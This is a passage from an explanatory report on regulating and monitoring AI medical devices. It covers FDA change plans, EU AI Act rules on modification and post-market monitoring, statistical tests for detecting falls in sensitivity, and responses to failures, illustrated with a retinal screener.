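| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays close to the original's | Claiming to predict a patient's decline before it starts |
| Skin lesion analysis | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version that patients use themselves |
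| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at the sites that treat them | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Retraining that improves both sensitivity and specificity | Advertising better results for a group of children that the plan did not mention |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more models of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
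| Cancer imaging with a drug | Faster detection without unacceptable losses in accuracy | A new group of patients, or a new dose of the drug |

The size of the technical change matters less than whether the plan contains a suitable test for it. The maker of the alarm software followed its protocol and discovered that the retrained model could also predict a patient's decline. It still needs a new application to advertise this ability, because nobody had agreed how to measure predictions. In the stricter ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the update fell outside the plan solely because the maker could not use the source of correct answers it had promised.

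The FDA approves a change plan before anyone knows the test results, and when the maker next applies, it does not intend to re-examine whether changes made according to the plan were adequate. It therefore relies heavily on the maker to run the tests honestly. Spot checks on copies of the software taken from clinics would be especially useful for products with change plans.

### The EU's rule on substantial modifications

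Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

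A planned camera update for the retinal screener could therefore avoid a new assessment under the Act, much as it could avoid a new application in the United States. But medical device law has its own rules on changes, so the maker might still need a notified body's approval.

The bigger difference from the FDA's approach is who approves the plan. If a notified body assessed the system under Annex VII, the provider must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. A company that sells hiring software under internal control writes and approves its own plan, and later decides whether an update fits it. A vague entry such as "periodic retraining to improve performance" could then cover almost any update. An authority that inspects such a company should ask for the pass criteria and the date the company wrote them.

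The rule also applies to customers. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by retraining it on local patient data without the provider's involvement, takes on the provider's obligations.

### Systems that keep learning

The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests limiting how far the updates can go. Such a device is difficult to test because it can change during the trial. Suppose the clinics using the retinal screener see 1,000 patients a month, of whom 100 have the disease. Collecting the 283 cases for a trial would take almost three months. If the screener updated itself every night, the last patient would be screened by a model about 85 updates newer than the one used for the first patient, and the trial would not measure the sensitivity of any single version.

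Learning from everyday use can also make the screener worse. Specialists mostly see the patients it refers, so their corrections would cover its false referrals but rarely its missed cases. A model trained only on these corrections would refer fewer people, making fewer false referrals but missing more disease.

The maker can avoid most of this by letting a separate copy learn, freezing it every few months and testing the frozen version before release. Retinal disease changes little from month to month, so patients lose almost nothing by waiting for an update. The delay would do more harm in a system that detects payment fraud, because criminals change their methods within days. Limits enforced by ordinary code, such as a maximum share of payments that the fraud system may block, would at least contain the damage from a bad update.

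AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, can change without retraining because they may store memories of earlier tasks that alter what they do next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes during use. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider of such an agent would have to log what the agent stores and be able to reset it, since otherwise nobody could tell a planned adaptation from a substantial modification.

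### How ten small losses add up

A retrained model rarely performs exactly as well as the old one, so change plans often use a non-inferiority test. The maker chooses a margin $M$, the largest loss it considers acceptable, and the new version passes if the results rule out a greater loss with 95% confidence. Let $S_k$ be the true sensitivity after $k$ updates. If each version only has to match the previous one, the requirement is

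$$S_k > S_{k-1} - M,$$

which allows sensitivity to fall by up to $nM$ after $n$ updates.

Suppose the screener starts out detecting 90% of cases and each of ten updates loses one point. The margin is 5 points, and each test runs the old and new versions on photographs from 450 new patients with the disease. If successive versions disagree on 4% of these patients, each update has a better than 99% chance of passing. There is about a 95% chance that all ten pass, and if they do, the screener ends up detecting 80% of cases, below its pass mark of 85%. In a region with 10,000 cases a year, it would then miss 2,000 of them instead of 1,000.

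Stricter testing doesn't solve the problem. With a margin of 3 points and 1,500 cases in each test, all ten updates would still pass about 88% of the time. Each pass would be correct, because no single update loses as much as 3 points. In drug trials, statisticians call the same problem biocreep.

Comparing every version with the original changes the requirement to

$$S_k > S_0 - M,$$

so the total loss can never exceed the margin, however many updates there are, unless a version passes by chance. With the 5-point margin, the fifth update in the example would be exactly 5 points worse than the original and would have only a 5% chance of passing. Later ones would have even less. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent version, and its alarm software example sets the margin against the original.

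The comparison with the most recent version is still useful. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 94%, a new version at 88% would be acceptable compared with the original, but clinics would lose 6 points of sensitivity when they updated. Each version should also have to meet the absolute pass mark, because the patients may have changed since the first trial. If the original version now catches only 80% of cases, matching it would not show that a new version is good enough.

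The version treated as the "original" can also change. Once the FDA clears an updated version through a new application, that version can serve as the standard of comparison for later devices. If a maker applied every few years, its device's performance could drop a few points each time. Keeping the pass mark from the first certificate would prevent this.

### A change plan for the retinal screener

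The numbers in this plan are illustrative, like those in the screener's specification.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model so that it also accepts photographs from one named new camera |
| Outside the plan | Other diseases, patients or users; phone cameras; any change to the three messages |
| Training data | Photographs from at least ten clinics, none of which supplies test patients |
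| Test set | 450 new patients with the disease and about 4,050 without it. Staff photograph each patient with both cameras, in random order, and an independent laboratory keeps the photographs sealed |
| Sensitivity, old camera | Above 85%, and no more than 3 points below either the original or the current version |
| Sensitivity, new camera | Above 85%, and no more than 5 points below the original version with the old camera |
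| Specificity | Above 82.5% with each camera, and no more than 3 points below the original |
| Failure | The maker does not release the version. It may try once more, with new patients and a stricter confidence level |
| Release | Ten clinics for a month, then a tenth of all clinics, then the rest |
| Rollback | The maker restores the previous version within a day if the new one falls 15 confirmed cases behind it |
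| Information | Clinics receive the results for each camera before they install the update |

The margin is smaller for the old camera because its users gain nothing from the change. A clinic that can only buy the new camera might otherwise have no screener, so a slightly larger loss of performance is easier to justify there. If the first update is as good as the original, at 90% sensitivity, 450 cases give it at least an 80% chance of passing all these tests. This assumes that results disagree for 4% of cases with the same camera and 8% with different cameras.

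This test is larger than the screener's original trial. A plan spares the maker an application and a wait for approval, but the FDA still expects the maker to generate the same information it would otherwise have submitted.

The rollback rule depends on having results within weeks, but missed cases usually come to light much later. During the first two stages, the software therefore runs both versions on every photograph from the old camera and refers the patient if either version finds disease. The specialist's examination then shows which version was right. Over 10,000 patients, a new version as good as the old one would have about a 2% chance of triggering a rollback, while one with a detection rate 3 percentage points lower would have about a 99% chance.

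Clinics that switch cameras should keep the old one until the last stage is complete, in case they have to go back to the previous version, which cannot read photographs from the new camera.

The FDA also asks makers whether they would rerun old patient data on an improved model. If a new version catches more disease, it could find cases among patients the old version cleared. The clinic would need a way to contact those patients, and the plan should specify who is responsible for this.

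### When a supplier changes the model

The maker can follow its plan and still lose control of the product if the screener runs on another company's general-purpose model. If the maker's code calls that model over the internet, the supplier can replace it overnight. The maker's own software would still match the certified version, and the clinic would still see the same three messages, but nobody would know the screener's new sensitivity.

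The simplest protection is a version lock, which means the maker's software always requests one dated version of the model. The maker should check what the supplier promises to keep fixed, because the same model can give different answers if the supplier changes its safety filters, hidden instructions, image resizing, or arithmetic precision. A lock also lasts only as long as the supplier keeps that version running. IDx-DR's trial took about six months to enrol 900 patients, so two months' notice of a version's withdrawal would be far too short for a new trial. A maker that already has an unused, sealed set of photographs could test a replacement in days.

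The maker has much better control if it runs a copy of the model on its own computers. It can do this with openly available models, and sometimes with a supplier's model by agreement. The maker then has to find and fix security problems itself, and a locked version keeps its faults until somebody fixes them. The change plan should therefore include a fast route for urgent security fixes, with a short test before release and the full test soon afterwards.

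If the model stays with the supplier, the contract should cover at least these points:

- the supplier will not change the model, filters or settings without notice;
- the notice period is longer than the time needed for a new test;
- the old and new versions will both be available during that test;
- the supplier will keep enough records to show which version answered each request.

Article 25 of the AI Act supports part of this. It generally requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component for a high-risk system specifies the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. It does not oblige the supplier to keep a model unchanged. A small medical company may also have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer, and compensation for a broken contract would arrive long after the patients had received the wrong message. The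 maker can detect some unannounced changes by sending the same hundred photographs every day and comparing the scores with stored ones.

Whether a change plan can cover a replacement model depends on how narrow the product is. The FDA's guidance applies to generative devices, but officials said in the FDA webinar that it has no specific recommendations for them. A maker cannot describe the training data or design of a model that its supplier has not built yet. For the screener, the maker could reasonably propose to test any replacement without knowing how it was built, because the full trial measures errors on the product's only task. This approach is much weaker for an assistant that answers in free text, because the maker wrote its tests with the old model's mistakes in mind and a new model may make different ones.

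A shop with such an assistant would at least not need to retest a refund limit that ordinary code enforces, since changing the model does not affect it.

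## Monitoring performance in use

A certified screener can get worse even if nobody changes its code. The patients it screens may be older than before, a camera lens may get scratched, and specialists may revise what counts as disease. The maker finds out through post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence about a product in use. Monitoring is especially important in medicine because there is often little earlier evidence that a product helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission for only three. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

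### What each signal shows

The signals that arrive fastest are mostly the weakest evidence about errors.

| Signal | When it arrives | What a change may mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness or patients' ages | Same day | A new camera, different patients or careless photography | Whether the screener makes more mistakes |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients referred | Same day | More disease, worse photographs or more errors | Which of these happened |
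| Errors against ground truth | Days to months | Sensitivity or specificity has changed | Why it changed |
| Overrides by clinicians | Same day | Clinicians disagree with the software more often | Who was right, and which errors nobody noticed |
| Complaints and problem reports | Irregularly | A serious or unexpected fault | How common the fault is |

A large change in performance can be hard to see in a system's outputs. If the screener's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and one patient in ten has the disease, it refers 18% of patients. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it refers 17%, but with 1,000 patients a week the rate typically varies by about a point by chance. If the share of patients with the disease rose from 10% to 11.4% at the same time, the referral rate would stay at about 18%. Outputs are more useful for finding local faults. If one clinic's share of "too poor to judge"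 messages doubles, somebody should look at its camera that day.

A fall in overrides is also ambiguous, since the software may be making fewer mistakes or clinicians may have stopped checking it. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, raised a similar problem in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but the clinician may only glance at it, and the hospital still won't know how often reviewers catch serious errors. To measure this, the hospital could add 50 old images with known disease to the ordinary workload, each with a wrong "no referral" message, and count how many the clinicians correct.

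Complaints come mainly from people who can tell that something went wrong, so few will be about missed disease. Reports are still a good way to discover faults that nobody thought to measure. In August, ECRI (2026) extended its problem-reporting network to cover AI errors in patient care. Reports to such a network can show that a fault exists, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many people used the product and how many errors went unreported.

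### Changed inputs and changed performance

Distribution shift is a difference between the data in testing and the data in use. Dolin and colleagues divide it into three kinds, which affect the screener differently.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose clinics begin to screen younger adults with diabetes. Younger eyes have clearer lenses, so the photographs look different from those in the trial. A test that compares the two sets will raise an alarm, even though the screener may well do better on the new photographs. A scratched camera lens also causes covariate shift, but it may make the screener miss disease.

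In **label shift**, the disease becomes more or less common, but diseased and healthy eyes each look as they did before. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same. The system still misses more cases if more patients have the disease, so a pass mark based on the number of people harmed may need to change.

In **concept drift**, the right answer for the same input changes. Suppose the screener catches 90 of 100 cases, and specialists then decide that patients with mild retinopathy also need referral. This adds 20 cases, of which the screener flags four. It now catches 94 of 120, or 78%. Monitoring inputs and outputs would not reveal this drop, because the photographs and the screener's messages have not changed.

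Performance can also fall because of an input change that nobody measures. For example, average brightness and the patients' ages might stay constant while more patients have small, faint signs of disease. Changed inputs are a good reason to check more patients, but establishing whether the screener has become less accurate requires correct diagnoses.

### How long a fall takes to detect

Suppose the clinics using the screener see 1,000 patients a week, of whom 100 have the disease, and specialists examine a random tenth of all patients. That gives about ten confirmed cases a week. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop needs

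$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

cases. Collecting them takes about seven weeks. Over that time the screener misses about 140 patients with the disease instead of 70, and the specialists' checks catch only about seven of the 70 extra ones.

If diagnoses arrive four weeks late because patients must wait for an appointment, the total delay grows to 11 weeks and about 110 extra patients are missed. Expert readers could grade the stored photographs within days, but in the IDx-DR trial they missed most of the swelling that a retinal scan found.

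Smaller drops in sensitivity can do more damage before anyone detects them. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 253 cases, which take 25 weeks to collect, and by then the screener has missed about 126 extra patients. Checking a fifth of patients instead of a tenth would halve both the time and the number of extra patients missed, but would require twice as many examinations.

### Checking only the patients the software flags

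The cheapest source of diagnoses is the specialist clinic, which examines the referred patients anyway. But the specialists see only the cases that the screener caught, so sensitivity calculated from their records is always 100%. The share of referrals they confirm also changes little when sensitivity falls. At 90% sensitivity, the screener refers 180 of the 1,000 patients, and the specialists confirm disease in 90 of them, or 50%. At 80%, they confirm 80 of 170, or 47%, although the number of missed cases has doubled from 10 to 20.

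Adding a few cleared patients to the records does not fix this if the maker simply pools everyone. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% and specialists also examine a random tenth of the cleared patients. They find about two of the 20 missed cases. Pooling gives 80 caught out of 82, or 98%. Because each cleared patient had a one-in-ten chance of selection, each missed case should count ten times:

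$$\frac{80}{80 + 2 \times 10} = 80\%.$$

This correction also slightly reduces the work the checks require. The specialists already see the referred patients, so when the screener is working normally they need to examine only about 82 cleared patients a week, instead of 100 patients of all kinds.

The maker can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely by checking a larger share of the doubtful ones. Suppose 70% of missed cases are among the tenth of cleared patients whose scores came closest to the referral threshold. If specialists examine half of that group and about one in eighteen of the others, the variance of the estimate falls by about a third with the same 82 examinations. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every patient has a known chance of selection. But it could become very noisy if the screener starts giving low scores to patients who have the disease, so the maker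 should still check a reasonable number of patients outside the doubtful group.

Clinicians should not choose the sample. They would tend to pick patients with symptoms, who are more likely to have the disease, and nobody could calculate the right weights. Missed appointments cause a similar problem, which is another reason to have experts grade the stored photographs of everyone selected.

### When treatment hides the right answer

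A model that predicts an illness can appear less accurate than it is if its alerts lead to treatment that prevents the illness. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half the cases. The records then show only 20 cases, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. More effective treatment would lower this figure further, and a hospital might switch off a model that was saving lives.

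Alerts can also bias the error rate in the opposite direction by prompting the tests and treatment that define a sepsis case. When both effects are present, a hospital must estimate the size of each to correct the error rate.

One partial solution is to collect evidence before treatment can affect it, such as a blood sample taken at the time of the alert. Another is to compare patients whose scores are just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, but doctors receive alerts only for the first group. If sepsis is clearly rarer in the first group, the alerts are probably preventing some of it. This comparison needs many patients near the threshold, and it cannot measure how well the model ranks everyone else.

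The retinal screener largely avoids the problem because specialists examine a patient's eyes before treating them.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

The seven-week calculation is for a single test, but a maker who monitors a product continuously has to keep testing. If it runs 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

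$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

Staff who have investigated several false alarms will reasonably start to ignore alarms. Running each weekly test on all the data collected so far is a little better than testing only the new data, because successive tests share most of their data. But if the maker keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

The maker could make the weekly test stricter to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. With ten confirmed cases a week, the maker would then raise an alarm only if the screener missed six or more. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, it would take about three years on average to detect the drop. The test is so weak because it uses only the current week's cases and ignores the evidence from earlier weeks.

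A sequential test accumulates evidence and still limits false alarms over any length of time. In a simple version, the maker starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every confirmed case of disease. A missed case is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, so the maker multiplies the score by 2. A caught case is 8/9 as likely, so it multiplies the score by 8/9. After $n$ cases with $m$ misses, the score is

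$$E = 2^m \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{n-m}.$$

If sensitivity is still 90%, the expected multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The maker can therefore check the score after every patient, indefinitely, and raise an alarm at 20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If sensitivity is 80% from the start, the alarm comes after about 75 cases on average, or between seven and eight weeks.

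This simple version is very slow to detect a drop in sensitivity if the screener works well at first. After a normal year with 520 confirmed cases, the score would typically be about 0.000000005. If sensitivity then dropped to 80%, the score would need about another year to reach the alarm level of 20. To shorten the delay, the maker can start a new score every quarter, keep the old ones running and raise the alarm level to 80. Together, the four scores started in a year then have at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. A drop would take roughly 10 to 16 weeks to detect, depending on when in the quarter it happened. That is slower than the single test, but the maker could run that test only once and would have to start it at exactly the right time.

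### Combining a few diagnoses with many machine labels

Specialists are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use the patients nobody checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the right answers for the unchecked cases. They then use the checked cases to measure how misleading those guesses are. The estimated error rate is

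$$\hat{R} = \eta\, m_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(t_{\text{checked}} - \eta\, m_{\text{checked}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the error rate according to the second model, $t$ is the error rate according to the specialists, and $\eta$ controls how heavily the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the second model disagrees with the screener on 8% of the unchecked patients. Among the checked patients it disagrees on 7%, but the specialists find that the screener was wrong on 10%. The disagreement rate was 3 points too low there, so the screener's estimated error rate for all patients is 8% + 3% = 11%.

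The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a poor model saves little work. With 100 checked and 900 unchecked patients, the best choice of $\eta$ reduces the variance by about 44% if the two ways of counting errors have a correlation of 0.7, but only by about 8% if it is 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues combine these estimates with a sequential test. They calculate a lower limit for the average error rate since release, and this limit holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. The test raises an alarm when the limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error rate plus a tolerance. For the retinal screener, the maker should count only missed disease, because a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the overall error rate from 10% to 11% but doubles the share of patients with missed disease from 1% to 2%.

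In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to small photographs. Each step had one correctly labelled photograph and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the correct labels. A method that used no correct labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another experiment, a small language model began to receive questions it could not answer. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only correct labels did so at about step 530. With different second models, the alarm came between about step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1, and step 509 for the weakest.

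These savings are useful but modest, about 20% of the delay in the first experiment. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a maker that wanted 5% would have to wait longer. Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free because it assumes nothing about the second model or how the data change over time, but it does require the checked cases to be a random sample of the current ones. If clinicians choose whom to check, the correction can be wrong.

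The method also averages over the whole time since release, because it is meant to detect persistent problems. Suppose the screener misses 10% of cases for a year and then starts missing 20%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average would take another full year to pass the 15% limit. A maker using this method should therefore restart the average regularly.

Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reports that Cognita Imaging will use FDA funding to develop a framework in which several language models evaluate AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and even a million examinations would not reveal them unless radiologists checked a random sample.

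### Monitoring without any diagnoses

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that needs no correct answers after release. It relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, because the training data did not determine the answer.

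1. **Training.** The maker trains the network so that its last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each input.
2. **Calibration.** The maker draws many sets of predictions for batches of familiar data and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main prediction. Repeating this gives a normal range.
3. **Use.** The maker does the same with each batch of new data. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than, say, 90% of the values from calibration.

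D3M can raise few alarms when changes in the data don't harm a model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change.

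Results were less consistent with small batches. D3M detected the problem 89% of the time with 10 lymph node slides from a new hospital and 99% with 50. For heart disease records, the detection rate was 38% with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and results varied widely between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on heart disease with 20 or 50 patients, but it requires the training data and retrains models during monitoring. D3M does neither, so a clinic could run it without holding other patients' records.

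D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of the method with two possible answers. They assume that the right answer for any given input stays the same, so they don't cover concept drift. If specialists redefined retinopathy, the plausible models would agree as much as before, but they would all be wrong. The disagreement must also be large compared with the change in the inputs to imply a loss of accuracy.

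The 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a maker that tested one batch a week would expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. D3M also doesn't measure sensitivity, so the maker can't tell from a high score whether the screener is missing disease or making needless referrals. Its best use is probably to decide when specialists should check more patients, beyond the smaller random sample they check all the time.

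### Should statistical tests be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests should replace the occasional manual checks that are common in digital health. They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount. Another test compares performance with a fixed minimum. They would also look for changes in where errors occur, which an average can hide. A maker that finds such a change would identify the affected group and collect more diagnoses from it.

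The main benefit is that the maker must state in advance how large a fall in performance matters and how often it will accept a false alarm. Otherwise, it can explain away each bad month as chance. Dolin and colleagues prefer this approach to updating the model continuously, which requires frequent correct labels and makes it hard to tell which version caused an error.

In the two-stage sequence, a maker checks performance only after detecting a change in the data. This misses concept drift unless the first test includes the correct answers, which are the hardest data to get. It is safer to check performance on a small random sample continuously and use changes in the inputs to trigger extra checks.

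A test that finds no fall in performance can also give false reassurance. The proposed tests assume that performance is acceptable and look for evidence against it, so they will almost never raise an alarm for a maker with very few diagnoses. If specialists confirm ten cases and the screener caught nine, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. If it caught 117 of 130, the lower limit is about 85%. A monitoring report should therefore give the number of confirmed cases and the confidence interval, and an assessor could require the lower limit to stay above a stated minimum.

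Testing many groups or measurements at once multiplies false alarms, just as testing every week does. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control for this. Their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, although patients at one clinic share a camera and staff. They limit their proposal to models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and leave language models for later work.

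### Who should collect the data

Clinics have the photographs and can arrange follow-up examinations. A single clinic can detect a broken camera, but it has too few patients to detect a moderate loss of sensitivity. A clinic that screens 20 people a week and checks a tenth of them would need more than six years to collect 69 confirmed cases.

The maker knows the software best and can combine data from every clinic that uses it, but it loses money if it finds a problem. It could choose easy patients for checking, change the definition of a missed case, or delay an analysis. An assessor has less reason to do these things, but it may depend on the maker for future fees. A regulator can compare competing products and require makers to share data, but it usually has no direct access to patients or images.

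It makes sense to divide the work. Clinics would keep the photographs, the software version and the outcome for every patient. An independent laboratory would randomly select patients and have experts grade their photographs without seeing the screener's message. The maker would analyse the results and look for causes. The laboratory would send the counts directly to the regulator, so that the maker could not withhold a bad quarter's results. The maker should pay for the checks, since otherwise clinics would have a reason to do as few as possible.

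Privacy limits how much data anyone can pool. For most of these tests, the laboratory can send the regulator weekly counts of caught and missed cases by clinic and age group, without names or photographs. Counts for very small groups may still identify someone, so the laboratory would have to combine those groups.

### Article 72 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives the main responsibility for monitoring to the provider. Article 72, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and where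 relevant the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission was to set a template and a list of required elements in a binding act by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced the binding act with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to uses such as hiring. A provider that waits for the template will have little time to arrange access to data.

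A provider whose product already has a monitoring plan under another product law can add the AI Act's elements to that plan, if the result gives equivalent protection. The maker of the retinal screener could therefore run one monitoring system for both the AI Act and medical device law.

Article 72 does not specify how many cases to check, how to choose them or how large a fall in performance should trigger action. A provider could comply with its wording by producing a monthly chart of referral rates, which would barely change if sensitivity dropped to 80%. The provider could argue that the chart was proportionate, and an authority would need statistical expertise to explain why it was inadequate. The Commission could prevent much of this by adding fields to the template for the source of ground truth, the sampling method, the smallest fall the plan can detect and the expected delay in detecting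 it.

Under Article 72, deployers, the organisations using a system, "may" provide data, so the provider depends on their cooperation. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. The screener's maker could therefore put the random checks into those instructions and into its contracts with clinics. The gap is larger for law-enforcement deployers, because Article 72 excludes their sensitive operational data. These deployers use some of the systems whose errors are hardest for outsiders to see.

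Authorities can demand full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. The provision granting this access does not mention monitoring data, but authorities can request those data under their general powers over products. Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines.

### ECRI's work with the FDA

The United States is trying to build a shared source of evidence on how AI-enabled medical devices perform in use. In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on monitoring them. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its questions covered performance measures, data sources, how people interact with the devices and what should trigger a reassessment. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a separate research project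 on assessing such devices before and after deployment.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had described the project as developing a framework and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) calls it a nationwide surveillance system and reports that a group of hospitals will advise on the work, ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and the results will appear in public dashboards and independent reports. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If data collection starts after that, there will not be a full year of data before spring 2028.

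The project could solve the problem of small numbers, since hospitals that pool their cases can detect a fall in performance years before any one of them could alone. It also gives the analysis to an organisation that doesn't sell the devices. But the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so ECRI will probably have to concentrate on a few common ones. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better equipment and more careful staff than others, so the dashboards could make devices look more reliable than they are in an ordinary clinic.

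If the hospitals report only what happened to flagged patients, the dashboards will not show most missed disease, however many hospitals take part. Clinics would learn more about a screener's sensitivity from even a few hundred randomly selected cases a month, checked and graded the same way everywhere, than from millions of records of its outputs.

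## Responding to failures and judging whether the regime works

Before the retinal screener goes on sale, its maker, the regulator and the clinics should agree on how to respond if monitoring suggests that it is missing too much disease, including whether clinics can keep using it. They should not leave this discussion until a problem appears, because the maker then loses money for every day the product is switched off, and the regulator may be reluctant to admit that it approved a faulty one.

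### A ladder of responses

The triggers in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Who may order it | What patients get meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A statistical alarm, or a cluster of missed cases at one clinic | Maker, clinic or regulator | Screening continues, and specialists check twice as many cleared patients |
| Warn users | The fault is probably real, but nobody knows how far it extends | Maker, or the regulator if the maker delays | Screening continues, and staff refer anyone they have doubts about |
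| Narrow the domain | Most missed cases are in one group, such as patients with clouded lenses | Maker or regulator | Specialists examine that group |
| Roll back | The fault began with an update | Maker or regulator | The previous certified version |
| Suspend | Sensitivity is too low everywhere and nobody knows why, or the maker has hidden data | Regulator, or any clinic for itself | Expert readers grade the photographs, starting with the patients at highest risk |
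| Withdraw | The maker cannot fix the fault by an agreed date, or falsified its evidence | Maker or regulator | Another certified product, or specialist examinations |

Nobody has to take these steps in order. If the screener starts clearing every patient, clinics should switch it off immediately. The regulator needs the power to require every step, because a maker has a financial reason to stop at a warning. Suspending a certificate may not stop clinics from using the software unless a law or contract requires a valid certificate.

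The AI Act uses "withdrawal" in a narrower sense. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, withdrawal only prevents further supply of a system, while recall means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Clinics that already had the screener could keep using it after a withdrawal, so the last step on the ladder needs a recall as well.

A screener that falls below its pass mark can still be worth using where patients have few alternatives. In a region where only half of patients would otherwise see a specialist, and specialists detect 95% of cases, a screener that reaches 90% of patients improves detection as long as its sensitivity is above 53%. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, switching it off without a replacement would reduce detection from 67.5% to 47.5%. Where 90% of patients would see a specialist instead, switching it off would raise detection to 85.5%,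 so clinics should suspend it at once. A maker could exploit this leniency by neglecting regions that have no alternative, so a screener that stays in use below its pass mark needs a published warning and a deadline for repair.

Stopping the fault doesn't help patients the screener has already cleared. If a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes seven weeks to detect, the 140 or so missed cases are among about 5,800 cleared patients. To find them, experts would have to regrade all 5,800 sets of photographs, and clinics would have to call patients back. The response plan should specify who pays for this.

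### Reporting deadlines in the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority within a time limit that depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
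| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

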